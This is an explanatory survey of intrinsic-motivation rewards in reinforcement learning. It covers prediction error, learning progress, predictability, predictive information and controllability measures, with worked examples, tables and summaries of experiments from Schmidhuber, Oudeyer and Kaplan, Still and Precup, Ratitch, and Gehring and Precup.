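# Predictability and State Controllability as Intrinsic Motivation for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

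## The basic ideas of exploration, predictability and control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. When rewards are rare, random actions seldom lead to one, so since the early 1990s researchers have often added a second reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. They call it an intrinsic reward, after "intrinsic motivation", the psychologists' term for the desire to do something for its own sake.

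Most intrinsic rewards favour surprise or novelty. A smaller, more scattered group of methods favours states the agent already knows well, actions whose consequences it can predict, or situations it can control. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards within one learning system and sorted them into three families: curiosity, which rewards prediction error or uncertainty; entropy, which rewards visiting rare states; and competency, which rewards the ability to bring about distinguishable outcomes. Curiosity did best overall. The competency family covers control, but none of the three families, as defined there, rewards an agent for keeping to what it knows.

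### Acting for reward

At each step the agent observes the state $s$, which describes its environment at that moment, and chooses an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The task reward is the reward a designer fixes in advance to define the task, such as one point for reaching the exit of a maze.

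The agent does not aim at the next reward alone. As Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains, it tries to maximize the return, usually a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps late weighs about 0.37. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The agent has to estimate values from experience, and many algorithms do this by comparing successive estimates. After each step they compute the temporal-difference error, or TD error,

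$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the agent takes next, and they shift $Q(s,a)$ by a small fraction of $\delta$. A positive error means that the step turned out better than the estimate.

The agent learns only when $\delta$ differs from zero. If the estimates start at zero and no reward arrives, every TD error is also zero. If a reward follows only one particular sequence of 20 actions, with four actions to choose from at each step, an agent choosing at random will find it about once in a trillion attempts. Mazes are easier because many routes lead to the same place, but they can still be hard. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a nine-room maze where the only reward comes at the goal, and even the best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. The best-known failure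 comes from video games. The Deep Q-Network played many Atari games at a superhuman level, and it explored by usually taking the action it valued highest and occasionally a random one. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, it scored below a novice human (Achiam and Sastry, 2017, *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

### Paying for prediction error

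An intrinsic reward fills the gaps between task rewards. The usual recipe adds the two with a weight $\beta$:

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}.$$

The learning algorithm treats the sum of task reward and bonus exactly as it would treat task reward alone, so a designer can change what the agent seeks without changing how it learns. However, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and that if it never fades, the final policy may not be the best one for the task. They recommend that the bonus shrink to zero as the agent comes to understand its environment.

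The standard bonus, and the rival of everything that pays for predictability, is the prediction-error bonus. Alongside its policy the agent trains a forward model, which forecasts the next state from the current state and action. The bonus is large when the forecast is bad. In its simplest form it is the squared distance between the forecast $f(s,a)$ and what came:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \lVert f(s,a) - s' \rVert^2.$$

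Pathak and colleagues used this form, though they measured the distance between learned features meant to leave out whatever cannot affect the agent. The other common form is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the state that followed:

$$r^{\text{int}} = -\log_2 p(s' \mid s,a).$$

An outcome to which the model assigned probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits.

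If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around $f(s,a)$, surprisal equals the squared prediction error times a constant, plus another constant. The two measures differ more once the model also learns the width, because the same error then counts for less where the model predicts a wide spread. Achiam and Sastry tested surprisal with a learned width on five simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. Without any bonus, the median score was zero on every task. With surprisal, the agent did well on all five, and on the harder ones it clearly beat an agent rewarded with plain prediction error. The additive constant can also matter, because surprisal can be negative for continuous states, and an agent that can die would then gain by dying early. Achiam and Sastry therefore shifted their bonuses to keep the average from falling below zero.

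Both forms require a model that improves while the agent acts. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current agents built on large language models should not be called curious, because they vary how they sample from fixed weights but do not update any forecast of how the environment will respond.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the largest early test of the bonus. It trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward, in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents rewarded for errors in predicting the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, losing the game restores a wall that the agent has seen many times and can predict, so an agent that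 seeks prediction error learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues were cautious about what these results prove, because game designers lay out levels to draw players onward and the curious agent did worse than random play in a few games.

They also built a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found it. With the bonus added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time.

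### Entropy and mutual information

To say what happens when the world itself is random, one needs a measure of randomness. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is its average surprisal under the true probabilities:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because tails has high surprisal but rarely occurs.

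Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the entropy of $Y$ minus the entropy that remains, on average, once $X$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Let $Y$ be the face that a coin shows and $X$ a person's choice. If the person chooses which hand to toss the coin with, the face has 1 bit of entropy whether or not we know the hand, so the mutual information is zero. If the person instead lays the coin down with a chosen face upwards, and chooses each face half the time, the choice determines the face and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the person accidentally turns the coin over one time in ten, 0.47 bits of entropy remain once the choice is known, and the choice's influence on the face, measured by mutual information, falls to about 0.53 bits.

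Research on exploration often uses two kinds of entropy. Transition entropy measures how random the next state is, given the current state and action. State entropy measures how widely the agent's visits are spread across states, and it depends on both the policy and the environment.

### The noisy television

A forecast can fail because the agent has seen too little data or because the outcome is random. Epistemic (reducible) uncertainty is the kind that more data would remove, while aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty comes from randomness that no amount of data removes. A single forecast does not show which kind is present. For example, if a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed, the right forecast for its first toss is fifty-fifty, the same as for a fair coin, and the surprisal is 1 bit in both cases. After that toss, the agent can predict every later toss of the trick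 coin, but each toss of the fair coin still has a surprisal of 1 bit.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, state the general rule. Write $\theta$ for the unknown facts about how the environment works. For a model that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule,

$$\text{expected surprisal} = I(s';\theta) + H(s' \mid \theta),$$

with everything conditioned on what the agent has seen so far. The first term is what the observation will teach, and it dwindles as the agent learns. The second is the transition entropy, which stays where it is. A bonus made of surprisal pays for both at the same rate.

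An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching something it can never learn to predict. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its model's errors in 1991. In the same year he proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead, which later writers call learning progress. This reward should disappear where there is nothing to learn. A well-known example of the problem is a television showing white noise. The agent can't predict the pixels, so it keeps earning reward for watching them. Pathak and colleagues gave the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which may not be truly random but are still too hard for a model to predict.

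At first it was unclear whether this problem mattered in practice. Achiam and Sastry acknowledged that an agent rewarded for surprisal seeks out the noisiest transitions once its forward model is perfect, but they argued that it should have found the task reward long before then. Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they tested the thought experiment by putting a television in the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The delay came before the agents had found the goal, which is when Achiam and Sastry had expected noise to be harmless. Burda and colleagues add that a weak model, or a state that the agent sees only in part, produces the same attraction even without true randomness.

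Later work still uses the noisy television as a standard test. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on itself, and describes robust exploration near such noise as an open problem. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent rewarded for novelty with one that only pursues a goal, in a grid maze with one noisy room. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the other agent did. The noise mainly took up its time, since its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-pursuing agent.

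An agent rewarded for surprisal can stay attracted to randomness even when it has nothing left to learn about it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this with a small example. A machine has a display and an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark, or it can play with the display, whose digits and colours vary at random by a rule the agent already knows. An agent that maximizes discounted surprisal always plays, whatever the discount, because the display's random changes continue to produce reward.

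### Three rooms

If unpredictable transitions can trap an agent, one response is to reward predictable transitions. Another is to reward transitions that the agent controls. These are different ideas, although people often speak of them as one, and three imaginary rooms illustrate the difference.

Nothing in room A changes, whatever the agent does. Room B has a screen that shows one of four pictures, and every action brings up one of the four at random. Room C has the same screen and four levers, each of which reliably brings up its own picture. The state is the picture on the screen or, in room A, the room itself. All figures are in bits.

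| | Room A: nothing changes | Room B: random pictures | Room C: four levers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transition entropy | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Surprisal after learning | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Influence of actions on the next state | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| State entropy, random actions | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| State entropy, same action every time | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The values of 2 come from $\log_2 4$, the entropy in bits of four equally likely pictures. Influence is the mutual information between the action and the next picture when the agent chooses each action with equal probability. In room B, knowing the action doesn't reduce the picture's 2 bits of entropy, so the influence is zero. In room C, knowing the action removes all 2 bits, so the influence is 2 bits.

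The surprisal row describes an agent that has finished learning. An agent that doesn't yet know what the levers do gives each picture a probability of one in four, so its first pull of each lever in room C yields 2 bits of surprisal, the same as every press in room B. If one pull is enough to learn a lever, room C yields 8 bits in total and then no more, while a hundred presses in room B yield 200. As with the noisy television, rewarding surprisal would favor room B, even though only room C has something to learn.

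By the first two rows, rooms A and C are equally predictable. They differ completely in what the agent can do there. Rooms B and C, for their part, look alike to anyone who watches only the pictures while the agent acts at random. In rooms this simple, where the next picture does not depend on the last, the figures obey an identity:

$$\text{state entropy} = \text{influence of actions} + \text{transition entropy}.$$

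The 2 bits come entirely from noise in room B and entirely from the choice of lever in room C. A room can also mix the two. If each lever narrowed the picture down to one of two equally likely ones, and the levers together covered all four pictures evenly, 1 bit would come from noise and 1 bit from choice. Noise reduces control, but a room without noise does not necessarily offer any control.

The literature does not always distinguish controllability from predictability. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, call a state more controllable when the effects of actions there are easier to predict. By that definition, room A is as controllable as room C. Work on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states, uses the stricter sense of controllability, and its estimates are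 consistent with the table. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) includes a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. Estimated empowerment drops sharply at the teleporter entrances, which correspond to room B.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the control an agent could have from a state, from effective empowerment, the control its policy actually exerts. An agent in room C that always presses the same lever always sees the same picture. Its potential empowerment is still 2 bits because all four levers work, but its effective empowerment is 0 bits because its actions never vary and so carry no information.

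Methods that turn away from surprise reward one or another of four quantities, and the rooms sort them.

Some methods reward familiar states, those that are likely under a model of the agent's own past. The main example is *SMiRL* (2019), short for surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning. Room A is ideal for such an agent. In room B it does poorly whatever it does, because no picture there ever becomes more likely than one in four. Room C can be as good as room A if the agent settles on one lever.

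Other methods reward low transition entropy. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) combines a bonus for dynamics the agent has not yet learned with a penalty on noise. Once the agent has learned the dynamics, the reward favours transitions with less variance. Rooms A and C score equally here, whatever the agent does with the levers.

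Gehring and Precup reward small TD errors, which are not quite the same as predictable outcomes, because TD errors reflect only the randomness that affects reward. If one of the four pictures in room B gives a task reward of 1 and the others give nothing, the average reward per press is 1/4. A correct value estimate is then off by 3/4 a quarter of the time and by 1/4 the rest of the time, so the absolute TD error averages 0.375 however long the agent trains. If no picture gives a reward, the error drops to zero and room B looks as safe as room A, although its pictures are exactly as random as before.

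The fourth quantity is the influence of actions, and it alone ranks room C above room A.

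## From 1991: early rewards for familiarity and predictive power

Both of Schmidhuber's proposals of 1991 start from the error of the agent's forecasts. The first pays for the error itself and the second for its decrease. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, write the second as

$$r^{\text{int}} = E - E',$$

where $E$ is the error of the forecast for one situation and $E'$ is the error for the same situation after the model has learned from what happened.

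### Learning progress

Suppose an agent can either practise with a lever or watch a noisy screen. For each activity, the table shows the agent's average forecast error in successive blocks of practice and its learning progress, which is the fall in error since the previous block.

| Block of practice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lever: error | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
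| Lever: progress | – | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Screen: error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Screen: progress | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks error starts with the lever, leaves it once the error drops below 0.50, and then watches the screen forever. An agent that seeks progress stays with the lever because it gets no reward from the screen. Its total reward from the lever is at most 0.80, since the error cannot fall below zero, and the reward runs out when the agent has learned all it can. A blank wall also gives no reward, because the agent predicts it perfectly from the start and learning progress rewards only improvement in prediction.

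Whether this reward removes the pull of noise depends on how one measures improvement. Take a model that keeps a single estimate $w$ and moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new observation $c$. The error on that observation is $|c-w|$ before the update and $(1-\alpha)|c-w|$ after it, so the formula above gives a reward of $\alpha|c-w|$. This is the prediction-error bonus multiplied by $\alpha$, so with a fixed $\alpha$ the noisy screen keeps producing reward. The reward fades only if the model learns more slowly where learning does not help. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*. They compared 14 intrinsic rewards on a simple problem in which each action gives a data point to a different learner, and some learners face targets that are pure noise or that drift. Rewards based on the amount of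 learning worked well if each learner lowered its learning rate when it stopped making progress.

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes how a robot rewarded for prediction error might learn to run fast into a wall, because it cannot predict the bounce. Rewarding it for reducing its error over time would prevent this, but a robot with several activities could then earn reward by switching between them. For example, its error drops when it turns from a leaf in the wind to a white wall, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had the robot group similar situations into regions and measure progress separately within each. They tested this with a robot on a baby's play mat, with objects it could learn to handle. The robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn, then moved on to harder things,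 and it avoided situations where it could learn nothing.

### Rewards for the familiar

The same group also explored what other rewards they could build from the same ingredients. *What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) sets out a formal typology, partly because they found psychologists' accounts too vague to program and sometimes inconsistent. Their follow-up paper, the source of the formula above, divides the rewards into three classes. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how what happens compares with what the agent expected. Competence-based rewards depend on how well the agent reaches goals it has set itself. Morphological rewards depend only on relations among current sensor readings, such as how strongly they vary together.

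Most knowledge-based rewards favour novelty or learning, but a small change to a formula reverses this preference. *Motivational principles for visual know-how development* (Kaplan and Oudeyer, 2003) had already defined three measures of what is known. In the table, $P$ is the probability that the agent gives to an event, $f$ is how often a transition has occurred recently, $E$ is the forecast error, $\bar{s}$ is the recent average of a sensor reading $s$, and $C$ is a constant.

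| What the agent compares | Reward for the new | Measure of the known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event with past frequencies | $C(1-P)$ | Familiarity: $f$ |
| Event with forecast | $C \cdot E$ | Predictability: $C/E$, or $1-E$ in the 2003 paper |
| Reading with its recent average | – | Stability: $1-\lvert s-\bar{s}\rvert$ |

The two versions of predictability rank situations in the same order but give very different rewards. With $C/E$, halving the error from 1 to 0.5 adds $C$ to the reward, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 adds $10C$, and the reward has no upper limit. An agent with that reward would give up a great deal to make a nearly perfect prediction slightly better. With $1-E$, the reward cannot exceed 1.

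Oudeyer and Kaplan mostly declined to say what behaviour each formula would produce, but they expected that $C/E$ would typically not push an agent to explore. They still counted it as an intrinsic motivation because it corresponds to something people evidently want. They also warned that being able to predict a situation may have little to do with being able to change it, as in room A of the previous section.

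The 2003 paper had some evidence on what such rewards do. Its last experiment ran on a real AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The earlier ones, which tried the rewards one at a time, simulated the robot's head, which could turn sideways and up and down while a light swung back and forth in front of it. The robot perceived only the position of its head and the position of the light in its field of view. For predictability and familiarity, Kaplan and Oudeyer did not reward the level. They rewarded any increase from one step to the next and ignored decreases. Under either reward the robot explored. It became good at predicting, or familiar with its usual movements, and then broke away to try others, because a robot already at the maximum has to leave it before it can earn anything more. Rewarding increases in familiarity eventually took the head through its whole range of sideways positions. (The same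 rule would pay for every turn from the leaf to the white wall and charge nothing for turning back.)

For stability, they rewarded the level itself, and the result depended on which reading the robot had to keep stable. When it was the position of the head, the robot soon stopped moving. When it was the position of the light in view, the robot learned to follow the light. The formula was the same in both cases, but the light moves by itself, so the robot had to learn a skill to keep it stable in view, whereas it could keep its head stable by doing nothing. Later work on surprise minimization relied on the same effect.

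### Predictive power

Susanne Still and Doina Precup looked for an objective that would favour predictability without making the agent passive. Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, published in 2012 after circulating as a preprint since 2006, proposed that the agent choose its policy to maximize

$$I(s,a\,;s') + \alpha V - \lambda\, I(a\,;s).$$

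The first term is the predictive power of the agent's behaviour, or how much the latest state and action reveal about the next state. $V$ is the expected return, and $\alpha$ is its weight, which they suggest a robot could set according to its battery charge. The last term is the information that the action carries about the state. It measures how complicated the policy is and is zero for a policy that ignores the state. $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity is penalized.

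Predictive power is state entropy minus transition entropy:

$$I(s,a\,;s') = H(s') - H(s' \mid s,a).$$

Both terms are zero if nothing ever changes, and they are large and cancel if everything changes at random. To score well, the agent needs experience that varies a lot but that it could still have predicted at each step. The rooms from the previous section illustrate this, as does a fourth, where the screen steps through its four pictures in a fixed order whatever the agent does. The last column leaves out the action and shows only how much the current picture reveals about the next. All figures are in bits.

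| Room and behaviour | Predictive power $I(s,a;s')$ | Policy complexity $I(a;s)$ | State to next state $I(s;s')$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: random pictures, random actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: same lever every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: levers at random | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C: levers in a fixed order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D: screen cycles by itself, random actions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

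In room C, an agent that pulls levers at random has as much predictive power as one that works through them in order. Its choices are unpredictable, but it can predict what follows each one, so its randomness does not reduce its predictive power. The complexity term then breaks the tie in favour of random pulls, because following a fixed order requires the agent to look at the picture before choosing. Still and Precup intended that term to discourage needless repetition. Room D scores as high as room C, although the agent has no influence there. Predictive power is the sum of the information the state gives about the next state and the information the action adds. The objective counts both equally, so it rewards orderly variety whether or not the agent's control produces it.

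Still and Precup worked out a case where the two terms pull against each other. There are two states and two actions, stay and flip. In the reliable state both actions do what their names suggest. In the unreliable state, either action leaves the agent where it is half the time and sends it to the reliable state otherwise. An agent that only wanted certainty would reach the reliable state and stay for good, and its predictive power would be zero, because nothing would ever happen again. If it tosses a coin between staying and flipping, it spends half its time in each state and its predictive power is 0.5 bits. The best policy in the long run is to stay with probability 3/4. The agent then spends two thirds of its time in the reliable state, and the calculation is

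$$H\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{1}{3}\right) - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 \approx 0.918 - 0.333 = 0.585 \text{ bits}.$$

(The appendix gives about 5/4 bits, which must be an error because two states cannot carry more than 1 bit.) So the agent accepts some noise to gain variety.

They also derived the form that the best policy takes:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto p(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{D(s,a) + \alpha\, Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

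Here $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes the action overall, and $D(s,a)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of next states after this action differs from the average one. $D(s,a)$ acts as an exploration bonus added to the value. Suppose the agent in room C has seen the first picture 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The first lever then has a bonus of $\log_2(1/0.7)$, about 0.5 bits, and each of the other levers has a bonus of $\log_2(1/0.1)$, about 3.3 bits. In room B every button has a bonus of zero, however rare its last picture was. The bonus resembles a reward for novelty, except that it goes only to rare outcomes the agent can bring about or foresee. It still guides the agent when $\lambda$ approaches zero and the policy stops being random.

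The objective assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. If it does not, Still and Precup have it fit a model to its experience, so the bonus is only as accurate as the model. After one press of each button in room B, a model that counts outcomes would treat every button as perfectly reliable. More presses would correct the mistake, but the objective does not reward the agent for correcting it, as a learning-progress bonus would. Still and Precup ran no experiments and left the comparison with other exploration methods to later work.

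### Predictive information in robots

Roboticists had meanwhile tried the quantity in the table's last column, $I(s;s')$, on sensor readings. It is a one-step version of predictive information, the mutual information between the whole past of a data stream and its whole future. In 2008 Nihat Ay and colleagues studied it as a drive for autonomous robots. Because it leaves the action out, a robot cannot score well by acting at random, even when it knows exactly what each action does. It has to move in a varied but regular way, like the agent that pulls its levers in order. A steady gait is both varied and regular, which may be why the early results looked promising. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) write in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* that maximizing the quantity led separately controlled but physically connected robots to coordinate their movements.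 They also cite an experiment in which Prokopenko and colleagues evolved controllers for a snake-like robot, which moved more robustly when they selected for predictive information as well as distance.

This work had not shown that the drive helps a robot learn a task set by someone else. Zahedi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier robots, tested that by adding predictive information to a task reward with a constant weight. Their learning method shifts all of a controller's parameters slightly in one direction and then in the opposite one, runs each version for a full episode, and moves the parameters towards the version that earned more reward. For comparison, they repeated every experiment with the entropy of the sensor readings as the bonus, which rewards varied readings without requiring them to be predictable.

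They began with a task that conflicts with the bonus. A cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, and it earned reward only while the pole was within five degrees of upright. Balancing keeps the sensor readings nearly constant, so a successful controller has low predictive information. In 100 runs per setting, the bonus sped up learning at first, but the gain was not significant. At the largest weight, 5% of the maximum task reward, the controller trained without the bonus overtook the one trained with it after about 4,000 updates. Using entropy as the bonus instead improved both the speed of learning and the final performance at every weight they tried.

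In the second experiment, a six-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground, with a controller already suited to walking and a reward for distance covered. It learned quickly without either bonus, and adding one made no noticeable difference.

In the third and much harder experiment, a six-legged robot with a general-purpose controller of 156 parameters had to climb out of a walled trap, and it received no task reward until it was outside. The table gives the average number of updates before the robot got 5 metres beyond the walls, with no bonus and with a predictive-information bonus weighted at 1%.

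| Height of the walls | No bonus | With predictive information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The bonus helped more the harder the escape was. But with more training, robots without it did as well or better, because the bonus kept pulling the others away from the task. Zahedi and colleagues concluded that one should not generally combine the two rewards this way, and suggested reducing the bonus's weight over time. They had avoided that at first because they wanted a motivation that never switches off.

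The comparison with entropy weakens the case for predictability more. In the trap, entropy sped up learning about as much as predictive information did, and predictive information did not do better than entropy in any experiment. Zahedi and colleagues suspected that on the cart the predictability term merely dampened exploration, because the pole's motion was already regular and there were no more regularities to find. The trap was a fairer test, since the robot's body and the walls made its sensor readings uncertain, but there too variety in the readings accounts for the gain. A robot that gets no task reward until it escapes benefits from almost any incentive to move about. However, Zahedi and colleagues could not compute predictive information for the six-legged robots' sensors as a whole, so they added up estimates from 20 randomly chosen pairs of joints, which would miss any regularity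 involving more than two joints.

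## From 2002: controllability measured from value-prediction errors

Still and Precup's predictive power counts variety that an agent causes the same as variety it merely foresees. About ten years before that measure was published, Precup and her doctoral student Bohdana Ratitch, at McGill University, had worked on measures that distinguish the two. In *Characterizing Markov Decision Processes*, Ratitch and Precup (2002) looked for properties that make one learning problem harder than another. (A Markov decision process is a set of states and actions with their transition probabilities and rewards.) Two of their measures had a statistically significant effect on how well an agent learned. Ratitch and Precup (2003), in *Using MDP Characteristics to Guide Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, then used such measures to guide how an agent explores. *On Characteristics of Markov Decision Processes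 and Reinforcement Learning in Large Domains* (Ratitch, 2005) gives the fullest account of both studies.

### Randomness and control as properties of the environment

One of the two measures is transition entropy. The other, controllability, is the share of the uncertainty about the next state that disappears when one learns which action the agent took:

$$\kappa(s) = \frac{H(s' \mid s) - H(s' \mid s,a)}{H(s' \mid s)},$$

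where the agent chooses every action with equal probability. The numerator is the influence of actions, which work on empowerment treats as a quantity in its own right. If all actions lead to the same state for certain, the formula gives 0/0 and Ratitch sets $\kappa$ to 0. The room with four reliable levers therefore scores 1, and both the unchanging room and the room of random pictures score 0. If each lever narrows the picture down to two of the four, the score is 0.5. Since $\kappa$ is a share and not an amount, a room with two reliable levers scores 1 as well.

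Ratitch measured how transition entropy and controllability affect Sarsa, which learns from the TD error defined earlier, with $a'$ as the action the agent takes next. She generated 65 random decision processes, each with 625 states and two actions, and grouped them by these two measures. Agents learned better policies when controllability was higher and worse ones when entropy was higher. Controllability mattered most in the processes with the highest entropy, where an agent otherwise has trouble telling a good action from a bad one. The same trends appeared in 45 processes with continuous states. Together, the two measures predicted about a fifth of the variation in performance.

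To guide exploration, Ratitch added both measures to the value of an action:

$$K\,Q(s,a) + K_1\,H(s' \mid s,a) + K_2 \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\kappa(s').$$

The last term, forward controllability, is the expected controllability of the next state. It draws the agent to places where its choices make a difference. The middle term draws it towards randomness. Ratitch considers this useful because actions with more random outcomes take the agent to more of the environment, and their values take more samples to estimate. In a simpler version, the agent mostly takes the action it values highest, and the two measures only determine which action it tries when it explores.

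She tested this in 30 grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells with walls and slippery floors. The agent could try to move one cell, which worked 90% of the time, or two cells, which worked 70% of the time. The two-cell move has a transition entropy of 1.35 bits, against 0.46 for the one-cell move. The penalty was 1 for every step, 3 for hitting a wall, and 2 for slipping. Favouring either measure made learning faster than exploring at random in all six groups of grid worlds, and using both together added little. In the random processes, favouring noisy actions made the result worse in one case, when transitions were very noisy and the agent explored on only 10% of its steps. This was probably because the agent met more noise without collecting enough samples to average it out.

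### Minus the expected TD error

Ratitch preferred measures that do not depend on value estimates, because the estimates drift during learning while the transition probabilities stay the same. But somebody has to estimate those probabilities, and that becomes difficult when a state consists of many continuous readings. Gehring and Precup made the opposite choice in 2013. They built their measure from the TD error, which the agent computes anyway, and they reversed the preference for noise. For a fixed policy $\pi$,

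$$C^\pi(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,|\delta| \;\big|\; s,a\,\big].$$

The highest possible value is 0, for an action whose consequences never surprise the value estimate. After each step the agent updates its estimate of $C$:

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big), \qquad \alpha' = \beta\alpha, \quad \beta < 1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate for $Q$. If the latest error is larger than the running average, $C$ falls, and if it is smaller, $C$ rises. The factor $\beta$ makes $C$ learn more slowly than $Q$, so that it averages errors from value estimates that have had some time to settle. The agent then chooses the action with the largest

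$$Q(s,a) + \omega\, C(s,a),$$

apart from an occasional random action. With $\omega = 0$ this is ordinary Sarsa.

Gehring and Precup used absolute errors and not squared ones because a few extreme errors can dominate an estimate of variance. They also wanted a method that works when a table of states would be far too large. In that case the agent describes a state by a list of features $\phi$ and computes $Q$ as a weighted sum of them. $C$ gets a second set of weights $w$ for each action, with an update of the same form:

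$$w_a \leftarrow w_a - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + w_a^{\top}\phi\big)\,\phi.$$

The extra work grows in proportion to the number of features, while the work for rival methods that build a model of the environment grows with the square of that number.

Gehring and Precup's convergence argument relies on $Q$ learning faster than $C$. If the policy is fixed, $Q$ settles first, and $C$ then averages the errors of a $Q$ that hardly changes. They sketch this proof and refer to a standard theorem for the details. A learning agent, however, keeps changing its policy, and they say a guarantee for that case would require the policy to change slowly and the weight of $C$ to fade. They did not pursue such a guarantee because they saw no practical use in it.

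The value estimate stays free of the bonus because $C$ never enters $\delta$. When a designer adds an intrinsic reward to the task reward, $Q$ learns the sum of the two, and the designer cannot separate them afterwards. Here the designer can set $\omega$ to zero at any time and keep a $Q$ that estimates task reward alone. However, Sarsa estimates the return of the behaviour the agent actually follows, so with a large $\omega$ it learns the value of behaving cautiously rather than the value of the best policy. Q-learning computes its errors as if the agent always took the best next action, so it would learn the value of the best policy, provided the agent still tried the actions it usually avoids often enough to learn their values.

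### Slippery cells, lookalike states and a helicopter

The first experiment used a grid of 18 by 18 cells with a goal and several slippery patches. Each step from a normal cell gave a reward of −1, while a step from a slippery cell gave a random reward drawn uniformly between −12 and 10. The mean of that range is also −1, so an agent that compares expected rewards has no reason to prefer either kind of cell. The mean absolute deviation of the reward is 5.5 for a slippery cell (a quarter of the range of 22) and 0 for a normal cell.

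Suppose two buttons each end the episode, one with the normal reward and the other with the slippery reward. Both have $Q = -1$, but their $C$ values are 0 and −5.5. With $\omega = 0.5$, they score −1 and −3.75, so the agent would accept a guaranteed loss of up to 3.75 to avoid the slippery reward.

Gehring and Precup ran 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each. A map of the learned $C$ correctly showed the slippery patches. Agents that used $C$ learned faster than plain Sarsa. Their returns also varied less, partly because an agent that stays off the patches no longer collects random rewards. Results were most stable at a moderate $\omega$ for every learning rate.

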